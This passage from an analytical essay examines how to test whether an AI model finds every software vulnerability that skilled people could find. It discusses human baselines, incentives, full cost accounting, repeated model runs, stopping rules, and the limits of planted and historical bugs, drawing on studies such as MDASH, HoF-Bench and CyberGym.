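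The human testers didn't find every vulnerability that the AI found in this test, either. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose web page wouldn't load in modern browsers. The human testers gave up at that point, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem.

None of this measures how well today's models audit Firefox. The models are from 2025, and the test was on a live network, where many of the findings were default passwords, outdated software and careless settings. Nobody had to find a new flaw by reading source code. On a scale from 0 to 10, the participants rated their own skill at an average of 7.4 for attacking websites and 4.9 for attacking compiled programs, which is closer to the skill a browser audit needs.

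A recent source-code contest shows the same gap between rank and coverage. *Shuttle* (2026) describes an AI workflow that finished third in a public audit of smart contracts, which ended in November 2026 and had 896 researchers taking part. The workflow found 34 of the 72 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or medium severity (47%), and other participants found the 38 it missed. It found six of the eight high-severity vulnerabilities, which tied for the best result.

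To test the claim that a model misses nothing people can find, testers have to compare it with everything the group finds. A comparison with the best individual is useful for other decisions, such as whether a company should hire that person or run the model. Each person added makes the group baseline harder to match, so testers have to fix the number of people in advance and consider their combined hours when setting the model's budget.

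### Recruitment and pay

A flat fee, like the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid, attracts people who want to be sure of earning something, but it gives them little financial reason to keep looking in the tenth hour. Payment for results gives them that reason, but it also draws them towards the bugs that pay best. If severe bugs bring most of the money, people will ignore minor ones, and comparing a model with them won't show that the model misses minor bugs too.

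Public audit contests pay for results on a large scale. *SPECA* (2026) describes a four-week contest for the software behind the Ethereum blockchain, with a prize pool of $2 million. It covered 11 programs and drew 366 submissions, which yielded 101 valid issues. Contests on the platform Code4rena last only three to seven days. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) collected reports from 352 of them and found 1,361 high-risk bugs, or just under four per contest.

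Such contests have advantages as a source of baselines, since many people search the same code, a jury and the developers confirm the bugs, and the reports are often public. But the number of entrants and the length of the contest don't show how many hours anyone worked. The contest in *Shuttle* had 896 entrants and a prize pool of $50,000, an average of $56 per entrant. Some may have worked on it for a week and others for twenty minutes, so treating it as a search by 896 skilled people would greatly overstate the human effort.

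Some evidence from outside security suggests that incentives help. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), online workers answered mathematics questions, some alone and some with a chatbot. Workers paid for correct answers had higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons, but the improvement was small. A short quiz hardly tests persistence, so the effect on a 100-hour search could be quite different.

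A sensible way to pay people to audit Firefox would be an hourly fee plus a bonus for each confirmed bug in scope. Everyone who finds the same bug should get the full bonus. Splitting it would give them a reason to skip the obvious places, and the group might miss easy bugs.

Some elite researchers may already know of unreported bugs in Firefox. These bugs count as ones people can find, but a researcher may have spent months finding one before the test. Testers should ask participants to declare such bugs and how long each took to find, and count them separately.

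### Tools and help from AI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same conditions, including instructions and external tools. In a code audit, identical tools could handicap one side. People work best with a graphical debugger and a browser, which the AI agent ARTEMIS could hardly use, while a model can read long logs that would exhaust a person. It seems fairer to give both sides the same code, scope and instructions but let each use the tools that suit it.

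In a Firefox audit, the human auditors would need a working build, good code search, Mozilla's fuzzers and AddressSanitizer. When looking for sandbox escapes, they should also be free to alter the sandboxed code, as Mozilla's harness lets the model do. Without this setup, testers would partly be measuring how long it takes to prepare Firefox for an audit.

Whether people may use AI is harder to decide, because it changes what the result means. If they work without it, anything they find that the model missed was found by human skill alone, which makes this the cleanest test of Holley's wording. But many researchers now use AI every day, so a ban may make them slower than they are at work, and testers would have to supervise them to enforce it.

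If the people in the baseline may use the same model, many of their findings will come from the model. The test then compares the model working with a person to the model working alone. This is still useful to defenders, because attackers also have AI and could find bugs that a person and the model find together and the model misses alone. But it doesn't show that a person could have found those bugs unaided.

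*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) shows how unclear the human baseline can become. The paper studies a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which players exploit flaws or solve puzzles to recover hidden strings of text called flags. The contest had 95 participants and 17 newly written challenges. Of the 41 people who joined the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. The researchers gave them an assistant with access to Claude models.

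Before the contest, most players said they would work with the assistant step by step, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, players typically sent back the output after 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a suggestion. A security expert who read some of the logs thought that such players were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer, so their scores are a poor baseline for human skill.

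The researchers also ran four agents with three Claude models each on the same challenges, allowing up to three attempts at each. The best combination solved 12 of the 17 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place on the human scoreboard. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 of computing. Overall, agents did better than people on cryptography and worse on reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does.

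The developers of the best agent then went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional human guidance. It solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest. On one of the two, the agent had wasted its budget trying to run a program that needed a display, and it solved the challenge after a person told it to analyse the code instead. A person and the model together therefore solved two challenges that the model alone had not, even though the model outranked nearly all the human teams.

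Testers who can afford it should run two human groups, one with AI and one without, and assign people to them at random. A bug that only the unaided group finds is clearly a miss by the model. If only the aided group finds it, the logs should show whether the idea came from the person or the model.

### What a test should report

Few studies in this field compare AI agents with people. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and found that only 12 compared agents with humans, while 36 compared them with conventional tools. The 12 cover tasks including penetration testing, hacking contests and teaching, so even fewer are about finding bugs in source code. Nie and colleagues consider human comparisons valuable but hard to standardise, because expertise varies and people often rely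 on tacit strategies that benchmarks don't record.

Researchers who do include a human baseline often leave out details of how they ran it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They argue that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often describe models as "super-human". They also recommend ways to design, run and report baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) also found missing details in an audit of 101 vision tests. Of the 49 tests with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people.

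*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, says evaluators should at minimum state how much time human participants had and what resources they could use. It also covers incentives, the time participants actually spent, and any signs that they weren't trying. It warns that a badly run human test can set the baseline too low and exaggerate how dangerous a model is. In a test of Mozilla's claim, the same mistake would exaggerate how complete the model's search is.

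For a test on Firefox, testers would first choose the version of the code, the kinds of bugs in scope, the number of human participants and the trial audit they must pass. During the search, testers would log each participant's hours and tools and prevent participants from sharing findings. Once Mozilla has fixed the confirmed bugs, testers would publish each person's findings separately so that readers can compare the model with any individual or the whole group.

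Lin and colleagues meet most of these standards. They describe each participant's qualifications, list every finding by person, and acknowledge that ten people are too few for proper statistical tests. But the participants' written instructions don't mention AI assistants, so the instructions don't show whether the ten worked without AI. Holley specified no group of people, number of hours or set of tools in the April statement, so it has no measured baseline to check.

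### Substitutes for a measured baseline

Hiring skilled people for hundreds of hours is expensive, so evaluators often look for an existing figure. Lin and colleagues note that sets of contest challenges such as Cybench and NYU CTF Bench take their human baselines from sources that include the time the first team took to solve a challenge.

The fastest time to solve a challenge depends heavily on how many teams took part. Suppose 100 equally skilled teams start together, each with a constant chance of success at every moment and an average solve time of ten hours. The fastest would take about six minutes on average. With only ten teams, the fastest would take an hour, so the same challenge would seem ten times harder. Real solve times don't follow this model exactly, but the fastest of many attempts is still a poor guide to the typical one. Challenges that nobody solves have no fastest time,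 so a baseline built on fastest times leaves out the hardest ones.

Average human solve times can also be misleading. *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests attacks on AI systems, reports that people took an average of 41.6 hours on a challenge that 82% of them solved, while the models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. On another challenge, the human average was 2,439.9 hours. That would be more than a year of full-time work, so these figures probably count all the time between opening a challenge and solving it, including time spent away from it. Comparing those hours with a model's running time greatly exaggerates the model's advantage.

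Another substitute is to ask an expert how long a task would take. An expert who has seen the solution will probably guess too low because of hindsight bias. Even a good estimate is a single number, while the actual time varies widely from person to person. The intermediate players in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* took 1.69 hours on average for one puzzle, with a standard deviation of 1.98 hours.

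Sometimes a language model takes the place of the human expert. *BRIDGE* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to act as an experienced security analyst and estimate how many minutes a human researcher would need for a challenge. The prompt contains a warning that the labelled difficulty "may not reflect actual time required". If testers used such estimates to decide which bugs are hard for people, they would be comparing a model's performance with another model's estimate of human performance.

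News reports about AI and security most often use a bug's age as a substitute for a human baseline. Age measures the years since somebody wrote the faulty code, not the hours people spent examining it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg and a 20-year-old one in Firefox, but those ages don't show that people had tried and failed to find the flaws for all that time.

A bug that has survived for 20 years can be much easier to find than one that has survived for two. Suppose a skilled reader has a 1% chance per hour of noticing a certain bug in a neglected part of a browser. If people spend only ten hours on that code in 20 years, the bug has a 90% chance of surviving. Suppose another bug, in code that people study closely, is a hundred times harder to notice, so the reader's chance is 0.01% per hour. If people spend 5,000 hours on that code in two years, this bug has a 61% chance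 of surviving.

Firefox's XSLT code, where the 20-year-old bug turned up, may be a neglected area of this kind. A bug's age would be better evidence if Mozilla could say how many hours skilled people had spent auditing the code around it. Fuzzing hours wouldn't be enough, because a bug that fuzzers miss can still be obvious to the first person who reads the function.

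## Matching time, money and computing

Once testers have chosen the people and their hours, they need to give the model a comparable budget, B. The cost of a human audit is mostly wages, but a model's costs are harder to add up because they include computing charges and the work of people who prepare the search and check its results. Testers who leave out some of these costs give the model a larger budget than the people had.

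### What to count

| Cost | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Hours worked and hourly pay | Tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for), number of runs, machine time |
| Preparing | Building the software and learning the code | The same build, plus writing and tuning the harness |
| Choosing where to look | Part of the hours worked | Tokens if the model ranks the files, wages if engineers pick them |
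| Checking | Reproducing findings and removing duplicates | The same work, often on far more reports |

The price of a single successful run is especially misleading. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure only makes sense with hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

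*MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in mobile software, gives an unusually complete account of time and cost that includes failed runs. The 500 runs took 373.5 hours and cost $6,973, or about $14 per run. These figures cover only the agents' runs, so a comparison with people would also have to include wages.

Some studies deliberately leave out part of the work. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) measures how many tokens agents use to find known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The researchers tell the agent where to start and provide the small program that feeds inputs to the code. That makes sense in a study of token use, but in a real audit someone has to choose the target and write that program.

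Building a harness also takes skilled labour. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes a system that uses old bugs as hints for finding new ones. Park and Yun write that no algorithm can design such a harness, and that designing one takes expertise and repeated experiments. Mozilla notes that a harness may work for several projects, while the pipeline around it has to fit one codebase. A fair account would therefore include the full cost of the Firefox-specific work and divide the cost of the general harness among all the projects that use it. Testers can leave out the costs of training the model and educating the researchers, because token prices and wages already cover part of them.

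### The human labour behind the model's results

The security vendor Hacktron reports that one AI-assisted research session cost about $200 in tokens, plus one to two days of a professional's work. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $800 to $1,600, so counting only the tokens would understate the total cost by a factor of five to nine.

Tokens can also be the larger cost. In Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, 11 experts spent over 500 hours and 40 billion tokens testing the model in a month. One analyst used more than 10 billion of those tokens, which cost $41,700. At that price, the whole team's tokens would have cost around $167,000, compared with $50,000 for 500 hours of work at $100 an hour. But Tenable built its harness before the evaluation and doesn't say how long that took. It also warns that companies often budget for tokens but forget the engineers needed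 to check the findings.

People help at other stages too. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents to search operating systems, device firmware and websites for bugs. For Windows drivers, the researchers suggested where the agents should look and which kinds of bugs to look for. An agent testing one device asked them to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, recommended specific models, and needed somebody to handle the hardware.

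Checking can take longer still. In the same project, agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications after running a demonstration of each one. A second group of agents discarded about half the reports. People checked the rest by hand and still found many false positives, some of which worked only in the test environment. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found that models produce far more hedged findings than solid ones, and that each hedged finding takes human attention to dismiss. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, about 30% of the models' reports at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false positives, though the rate fell as the company taught the models about its systems.

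The largest backlog comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from those scans. Reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those the model rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. Unchecked findings wouldn't count in a test of the claim, and checking all 23,019 at two hours per report would take about 46,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 23 people. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public disclosure ledger.

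Suppose ten researchers audit Firefox for 100 hours each at $100 an hour, which costs $100,000. If the model gets the same budget, its developers might spend $20,000 on adapting the harness and $30,000 on checking reports. That leaves $50,000 for the search, or 2,500 runs at $20 each. If the testers count only tokens towards the budget, the model gets 5,000 runs. Adapting the harness would still cost $20,000, and checking twice as many reports would cost about $60,000, so the developers would spend about $180,000 in total.

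### Running the model many times

A model can find different bugs each time it searches the same code. Tenable saw the number of findings and their severity ratings vary by as much as 30% between runs with identical prompts. One run is therefore a poor measure of what the model can find.

The calculation is the same as for a group of human reviewers. If each run independently finds a particular bug with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02, 50 runs have a 64% chance of finding the bug and 200 runs have a 98% chance.

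Runs of the same model are often not independent, because they share the same training, harness and instructions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the harness never gives the model a file it needs to understand the bug, and that otherwise each run has a 4% chance of success. A single run then has a 2% chance of success, but no number of runs can raise the chance of finding the bug above 50%.

False positives accumulate too. The table assumes 0.3 false reports per run, none of them repeated, and two hours to check each one.

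| Runs | Chance of finding the bug if runs are independent | Chance if the harness may hide the file | False reports | Hours spent checking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 15 | 30 |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 60 | 120 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 300 | 600 |

Going from 50 runs to 200 adds $3,000 for computing, at $20 per run, and $9,000 for labour, at $100 per hour of checking. If the budget covers only 60 hours of checking, about half of the reports from 200 runs will go unread, and the real bug may be among them. Checkers could start with reports that several runs agree on, but then they would reach the hardest bugs last, because few runs find those.

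In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition helps. They work at AISLE, a security company whose AI system had found the 95 vulnerabilities in the test. They gave ten small or cheap models the files that contained the bugs and ran each model four times. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four. When the models also got a short summary of each component, four passes found 54% of the vulnerabilities on average, so one pass found about 37%. If every bug had a 37% chance of being found in each pass and the passes were independent, four passes would have found about 84% rather than 54%.

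Much of the gap exists because some bugs are far easier to find than others. All ten models found the same 21 of the 95 bugs, and none found 11 others in any of the four passes. Putting an average p into the formula therefore overstates how much repetition helps.

Using different models helped more than rerunning the strongest one. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four passes of the strongest. Twelve passes spread over three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, while the four passes of the strongest model cost $128. But a good result from a combination of models doesn't show that any one of them would pass the test alone.

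The component summaries raised the number of distinct findings by 25%, from 1,664 to 2,088, but successful rediscoveries by only 4%. Simecek and colleagues don't call the unmatched findings false positives, because some may be real bugs outside the test, but somebody would still have to check them.

Repeated runs can also waste money by repeating earlier work. Park and Yun found that similar old bugs led their agents to investigate the same ideas, so they kept a record of what the agents had already tried. Even so, in about a month their budget covered only roughly 750 of the 3,146 old bugs they had collected for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

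### Equal money, equal time or no new finds

Testers could match the two sides in several ways, and each suits a different reading of the claim.

| Rule | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | Whether the model finds every bug the people find for the same price | The result depends on wages and token prices |
| Equal elapsed time | Whether the model is at least as fast | Many copies of a model can run at once, at any cost |
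| Search until new finds dry up | Whether some category or difficulty of bug is out of the model's reach | It is expensive, and a quiet period may not last |

Giving the model and the human the same budget is the comparison closest to Holley's argument about defenders, who need to find bugs cheaply enough to cover a whole browser. The result can quickly become outdated as token prices change, and it may not apply in countries with different wages. Testers should publish tokens and hours as well as dollars, so that readers can recalculate the costs using current prices and local wages.

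If the model and the human team get the same number of days, the model has a large advantage. Ten people can work perhaps 400 hours in a week, while a company with enough computing can run thousands of copies of a model day and night. The comparison is still a fair test of speed, because a company racing an attacker would benefit from that advantage. But if the model misses a bug in that week, it might still have found it with another week.

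The third rule is the closest to "given enough time and resources", but it needs a definition of "dry". Suppose testers decide in advance to finish with 200 more runs, and those runs find nothing new. If the runs are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the chance that another run finds something new is about 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, the next find would take about 67 runs on average and cost about $1,300 at $20 per run, which a well-funded attacker would readily pay.

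To be 95% confident that the next find would cost at least a certain amount on average, testers have to spend about three times that amount without finding anything, so a $100,000 threshold requires spending about $300,000. They have to set the amount for this final search before it starts, because any long search includes some stretches without finds by chance. As with a fuzzer, the result applies only to the system that did the searching.

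Mozilla had not reached this point in May, when it wrote that Firefox still had latent bugs to find. The people would need a similar stopping rule, and following it could cost even more, because groups of people seem to run out of new bugs slowly.

### Plotting finds against spending

A curve of confirmed finds against spending shows how quickly each side is still finding bugs, which a single total doesn't show. Suppose that after each side has spent $100,000, the model has found 62 bugs and the people have found 30. If the model had already found 60 after $20,000, while the people are still finding one bug for every $3,000, the people may well overtake it.

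A curve also shows how far a ranking depends on the budget. XBOW, a company that uses AI for penetration testing, tested models on websites with known vulnerabilities. *Mythos for Offensive Security*, by XBOW's Ziegler (2026), reports the results. When each model could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, but its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was smaller. Its advantage was much clearer when the team compared success for the same number of output tokens. Mythos Preview was no longer the best when they compared estimated cost, because Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much per token as an Opus model. Ziegler concludes that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer is often better.

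The most useful curve for testing the claim shows what share of the bugs people found the model has also found at each level of spending. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger one might let the model find the rest. If it has levelled off below 100%, more of the same spending probably won't help. For example, when *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) raised its usual limit of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, seven of ten tasks remained unsolved. To draw such a curve, testers have to log the cost and findings of every run and decide how to spread the fixed costs of the harness.

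### A better model or more spending

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows the problem with measuring results without holding the budget constant. In June, the research group collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs (public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities) at 21 notable organisations using the model through Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these numbers to grow because vulnerabilities take time to appear in public records.

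This surge coincided with both the model's release and a large increase in spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. At $100 an hour, $100 million would pay for a million hours of human work. Organisations that search much harder will find more bugs even with an older model, so Epoch AI couldn't determine how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from the extra spending. It also couldn't say exactly what the search cost, because the partners may not have been paying for their credits.

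Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, but only after AISLE had isolated the relevant code, which removes much of the work of a real search. Epoch AI also noted that Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited networking library that several AI tools had already scanned. Partners such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks were more enthusiastic, but Epoch AI notes that they had received free credits and so were not entirely neutral.

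Test scores were inconclusive because, according to Epoch AI, the best models had nearly maxed out every public test of finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest substitute was a private Anthropic test in which models try to crash open-source programs. Opus 4.8 succeeded 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. There were better tests of building exploits, and on those Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

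Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that its improvement over earlier models on a fixed budget was unclear. It thought the main gains were probably fewer false positives and better judgement of which bugs matter. Counting only tokens would miss these gains, but they are valuable under full cost accounting because a team that spends less on checking can spend more on searching.

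Researchers would have to run an old and a new model on the same code, with the same harness and budget, to separate the two explanations. Anthropic's own comparison doesn't do this. Anthropic says Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But the Opus figure comes from a two-week search by Anthropic's researchers, while Mozilla found the later bugs with its own harness and a much larger team. Even a controlled comparison would show only how much the new model had improved, not how it compares with people.

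### Palo Alto Networks' three weeks

Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, did compare the models with human work. Its chief product officer, Klarich (2026), wrote on 17 April in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* that in less than three weeks, frontier AI had matched the effort that normally goes into a year of penetration testing.

In May 2026, Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* stated that three weeks of "model-assisted analysis" matched a year of manual penetration testing, "with broader coverage". By August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the company's testers had found as many vulnerabilities as they would normally find in a year. Effort, coverage and volume are different measures, and testers who find many vulnerabilities may still miss others.

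The company doesn't say how many people the year of testing involved, or how much labour went into the three weeks. Klarich says "hundreds of our best security engineers" had been assessing the models and working out how to use them. If 200 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on this for three weeks, they would have done 60 weeks of work, more than one tester does in a year. They may not all have helped with the search, so the real figure could be much lower. Without the labour figures, the comparison supports a claim about elapsed time but not about effort.

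The published counts don't settle what the year refers to either. On 13 May, Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), an update to Klarich's post, announced the results of a first full scan of more than 130 products. The month's advisories covered 26 CVEs representing 75 issues, and AI had found most of them. Axios reports that the company usually finds 5 to 10 bugs a month, so 75 would be 7.5 to 15 months' worth. The company usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month, so 26 is more than five months' worth. The blog flyingpenguin (2026) found only 23 CVEs in the company's advisory feed for that day.

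The work also differs in that penetration testers usually attack a running system, while the company's models scanned its source code. According to the update, good results required harnesses, background information and several different models, because each model found different things. The company was already rescanning its products using what it had learned, so the first scan wasn't exhaustive.

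Palo Alto Networks hasn't published how many of the bugs from a year of human testing the models also found, which is the most important omission for the claim. The models may have missed one flaw in its firewalls, which the company disclosed on 5 May and didn't credit to the AI scan. According to flyingpenguin, attackers first tried to exploit it on 9 April, two days after the company began testing Mythos Preview. The flaw would count as a miss if people found it without AI and the models had searched that code without reporting it, but the company's posts don't cover either point.

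## Testing on planted and historical bugs

Palo Alto Networks could count the bugs its models found but not the ones they missed, because nobody had a list of every bug in its products. The easiest way to get such a list is to use bugs that people already know about. Testers can plant vulnerabilities in working code, or give the model an old version of a program that contains historical bugs, which are real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. Either way, testers can measure the model's recall.

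### How the tests work

To test a model on a historical bug, testers usually take the last version of the code before the fix. They then remove anything that reveals the bug, such as the project's change history and any tests that the developers added with the fix. The model shouldn't have internet access, because it could look up the bug's public description.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether three models could rediscover six bugs linked to Mythos Preview. The bugs were in FFmpeg and in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux. As precautions, David and Gervais left CVE numbers, disclosure dates and authors' names out of the prompts and kept the answers outside the system that ran the models.

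The budget should cover a search of the whole program, because testers who point the model at the file containing the bug have already done part of the search. David and Gervais gave models the right file to learn how much difficulty remained. They allowed each model three attempts per bug, with limits that included 30 tool calls and 15 minutes for each stage.

Testers also need a rule for deciding whether a report matches a known bug. David and Gervais required a report to identify the right location, the underlying mistake, the way an attacker could trigger it and a plausible effect. They judged matches by hand because a keyword search can't reliably tell the intended bug from another one in the same file. In one attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was supposed to find a certain bug in an FFmpeg file but found another of the six, which was in the same file. They scored the attempt as a failure but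 recorded the find separately. In a search of the whole program, the find would have counted as a success.

Finally, testers count the misses and the false positives. Misses are easy to count from the list of known bugs, but false positives take more work because a report that matches nothing on the list may still describe a real bug. In David and Gervais's test, the models submitted 53 findings, but only six of the 54 attempts produced a match. Somebody would have to check the more than 40 remaining findings before calling them false.

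A model that reports a bug in every file would do well on a test in which every file has one. David and Gervais therefore recommend including code without known bugs. The fixed version of a vulnerable file is a good choice because the two versions differ only in the fix.

### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026) reports some of the best results of this kind. It introduces MDASH, a harness that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models at once. The agents first map the code and the places where an attacker could send it input. Auditor agents then look for possible bugs, and other agents argue for and against each one. After merging duplicates, the system tries to build an input that triggers each remaining bug.

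Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver it uses in interviews with security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted bugs, including locking errors and uses of memory that has already been freed. Microsoft has never published the code, so it assumes that no model saw the driver in training. MDASH found all 21 bugs and reported no false positives in that run.

Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two heavily reviewed parts of Windows: clfs.sys, which manages log files, and tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. The historical bugs were cases that the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports, had confirmed over five years. MDASH found 27 of the 28 cases in clfs.sys (96%) and all seven in tcpip.sys.

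| Test | Bugs found | Recall | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive (planted) | 21 of 21 | 100% | 87% |
| clfs.sys (historical) | 27 of 28 | 96% | 84% |
| tcpip.sys (historical) | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% |

The bound for the two perfect scores is the one for a run with no misses. For clfs.sys, the bound is the recall r at which a system would have only a 5% chance of missing at most one bug in 28. Solving r^28 + 28 × r^27 × (1 − r) = 0.05 gives about 84%. The perfect score on tcpip.sys is weaker evidence of high recall than the imperfect score on clfs.sys because it rests on a quarter as many bugs.

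If people found the clfs.sys bug that MDASH missed, that miss refutes the every-bug reading for MDASH as Microsoft ran it. It doesn't refute Holley's statement, which was about Mythos Preview, because Microsoft says it used generally available models for the work in its post. Microsoft doesn't describe the missed bug or state a budget for the search, so outsiders can't judge whether a longer run would have found it.

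Microsoft writes that the historical results show MDASH would have been useful at the time, but don't by themselves predict that it will find future bugs in clfs.sys at the same rate. The company regards new discoveries as better evidence about the future, and points to 16 vulnerabilities that its engineers found with MDASH in Windows networking and related services. These show that MDASH can find previously unknown bugs, but nobody knows how many it missed in the same code.

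### What the interview candidates found

Microsoft concludes from the StorageDrive test that MDASH can approximate professional security researchers, but reports no human scores. The candidates' results would be the obvious baseline. If candidates found an average of eight of the 21 bugs in three hours, for example, MDASH would be far better than a typical candidate under interview conditions, but perhaps not better than the same person given a week.

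To test the claim, Microsoft would have to count the planted bugs that at least one of its candidates found. If there were only 16, the lower bound on MDASH's recall for bugs that people are known to find in an interview would drop from 87% to 83%. Some candidates may also have found a bug that nobody planted. It would be worth checking whether MDASH found it too, because a miss wouldn't show up when its results were compared with the list of planted bugs. Microsoft could publish all of these figures without revealing the driver.

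An interview also limits how hard the bugs can be. Employers have little use for a question that no candidate can answer, so most of the 21 are probably bugs that a good researcher can find in a few hours, but Holley's argument is about attackers who spend months on a single bug.

### Why the scores may be too high

Planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. Whoever plants them usually starts from a known type of mistake, while a natural bug in Windows has already survived code review and testing. One natural bug that MDASH found involved six source files. Two parts of the program were each written as if they owned the same piece of memory, and both released it. The best evidence of the mistake was another place in the code where the programmers had handled the same situation correctly. Somebody could plant a bug like that, but it would take much more work than removing a length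 check.

A small driver with 21 bugs also barely tests the model's ability to search. The model will come across a bug wherever it looks, and there is little correct code for it to flag by mistake. In a browser, it has to choose among thousands of files, and most of the code it reads will be correct.

Historical bugs occurred naturally, but a test can include only the ones somebody has found. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and people have found 40 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones. A model that can find every easy bug and no hard ones would score 40 out of 45, or 89%, on the historical bugs, although it can find only half of the program's bugs. If testers picked seven of the 45 at random, the model would have more than a 40% chance of finding all seven.

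This bias matters for the claim because skilled people could find many of the other 45 hard bugs with more time. Microsoft also doesn't say how many of its 35 cases people found by fuzzing rather than by reading the code, which affects how much we can conclude from the scores.

The designers of a harness may also have learned from the bugs in the test. Microsoft says it built MDASH's agents through research on past vulnerabilities and their fixes. It also wrote a plugin for clfs.sys that builds log files to trigger suspected bugs, and it partly credits the plugin for the 96% score. If the designers studied the same 28 cases, the score partly reflects what they learned from those cases. They could avoid this by building the system from older cases only and testing it on newer ones, but Microsoft doesn't report having done so.

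Models may have memorized published bugs, as Anthropic suspected when Opus 4.6 rediscovered old flaws in Firefox. Even without a description of the bug, a model trained on the fixed code may flag the check missing from the old version without working out why the check is necessary. This is less likely for MDASH because the Windows source code is private, but outside researchers have published analyses of some flaws in clfs.sys. The safest historical bugs to use are those fixed after the model's training data ends, but there are far fewer of them.

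### Hints and CyberGym

In many tests, the model gets some information about the bug. CyberGym, a public benchmark, contains 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes. In its standard setting, the model gets the vulnerable source code and a short description of the bug, and must produce an input that triggers the bug. This mainly tests whether the model can reproduce a known bug, whereas a person auditing a program has to find bugs without such a description.

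The first published version of MDASH scored 88.45% in this setting, about five points above the next entry on the leaderboard. Microsoft's analysis of the failures shows how much the descriptions help. Of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, 82% had vague descriptions that didn't name a function or file. In a real audit, the model gets no description of the bug at all.

Microsoft then rebuilt the system. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports a new CyberGym score of 96.5%, but this counts any crash, even one caused by a bug other than the intended one. The team used the same models as before, so it attributes the improvement to the harness. It based its changes partly on the system's earlier CyberGym results, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other code.

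The new version failed on 52 tasks, which Microsoft sorted by the stage that went wrong:

| Stage | Failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | MDASH did not identify the intended bug |
| Validate | 10 | MDASH wrongly rejected the intended bug as a false positive |
| Prove | 34 | MDASH could not build a working demonstration |

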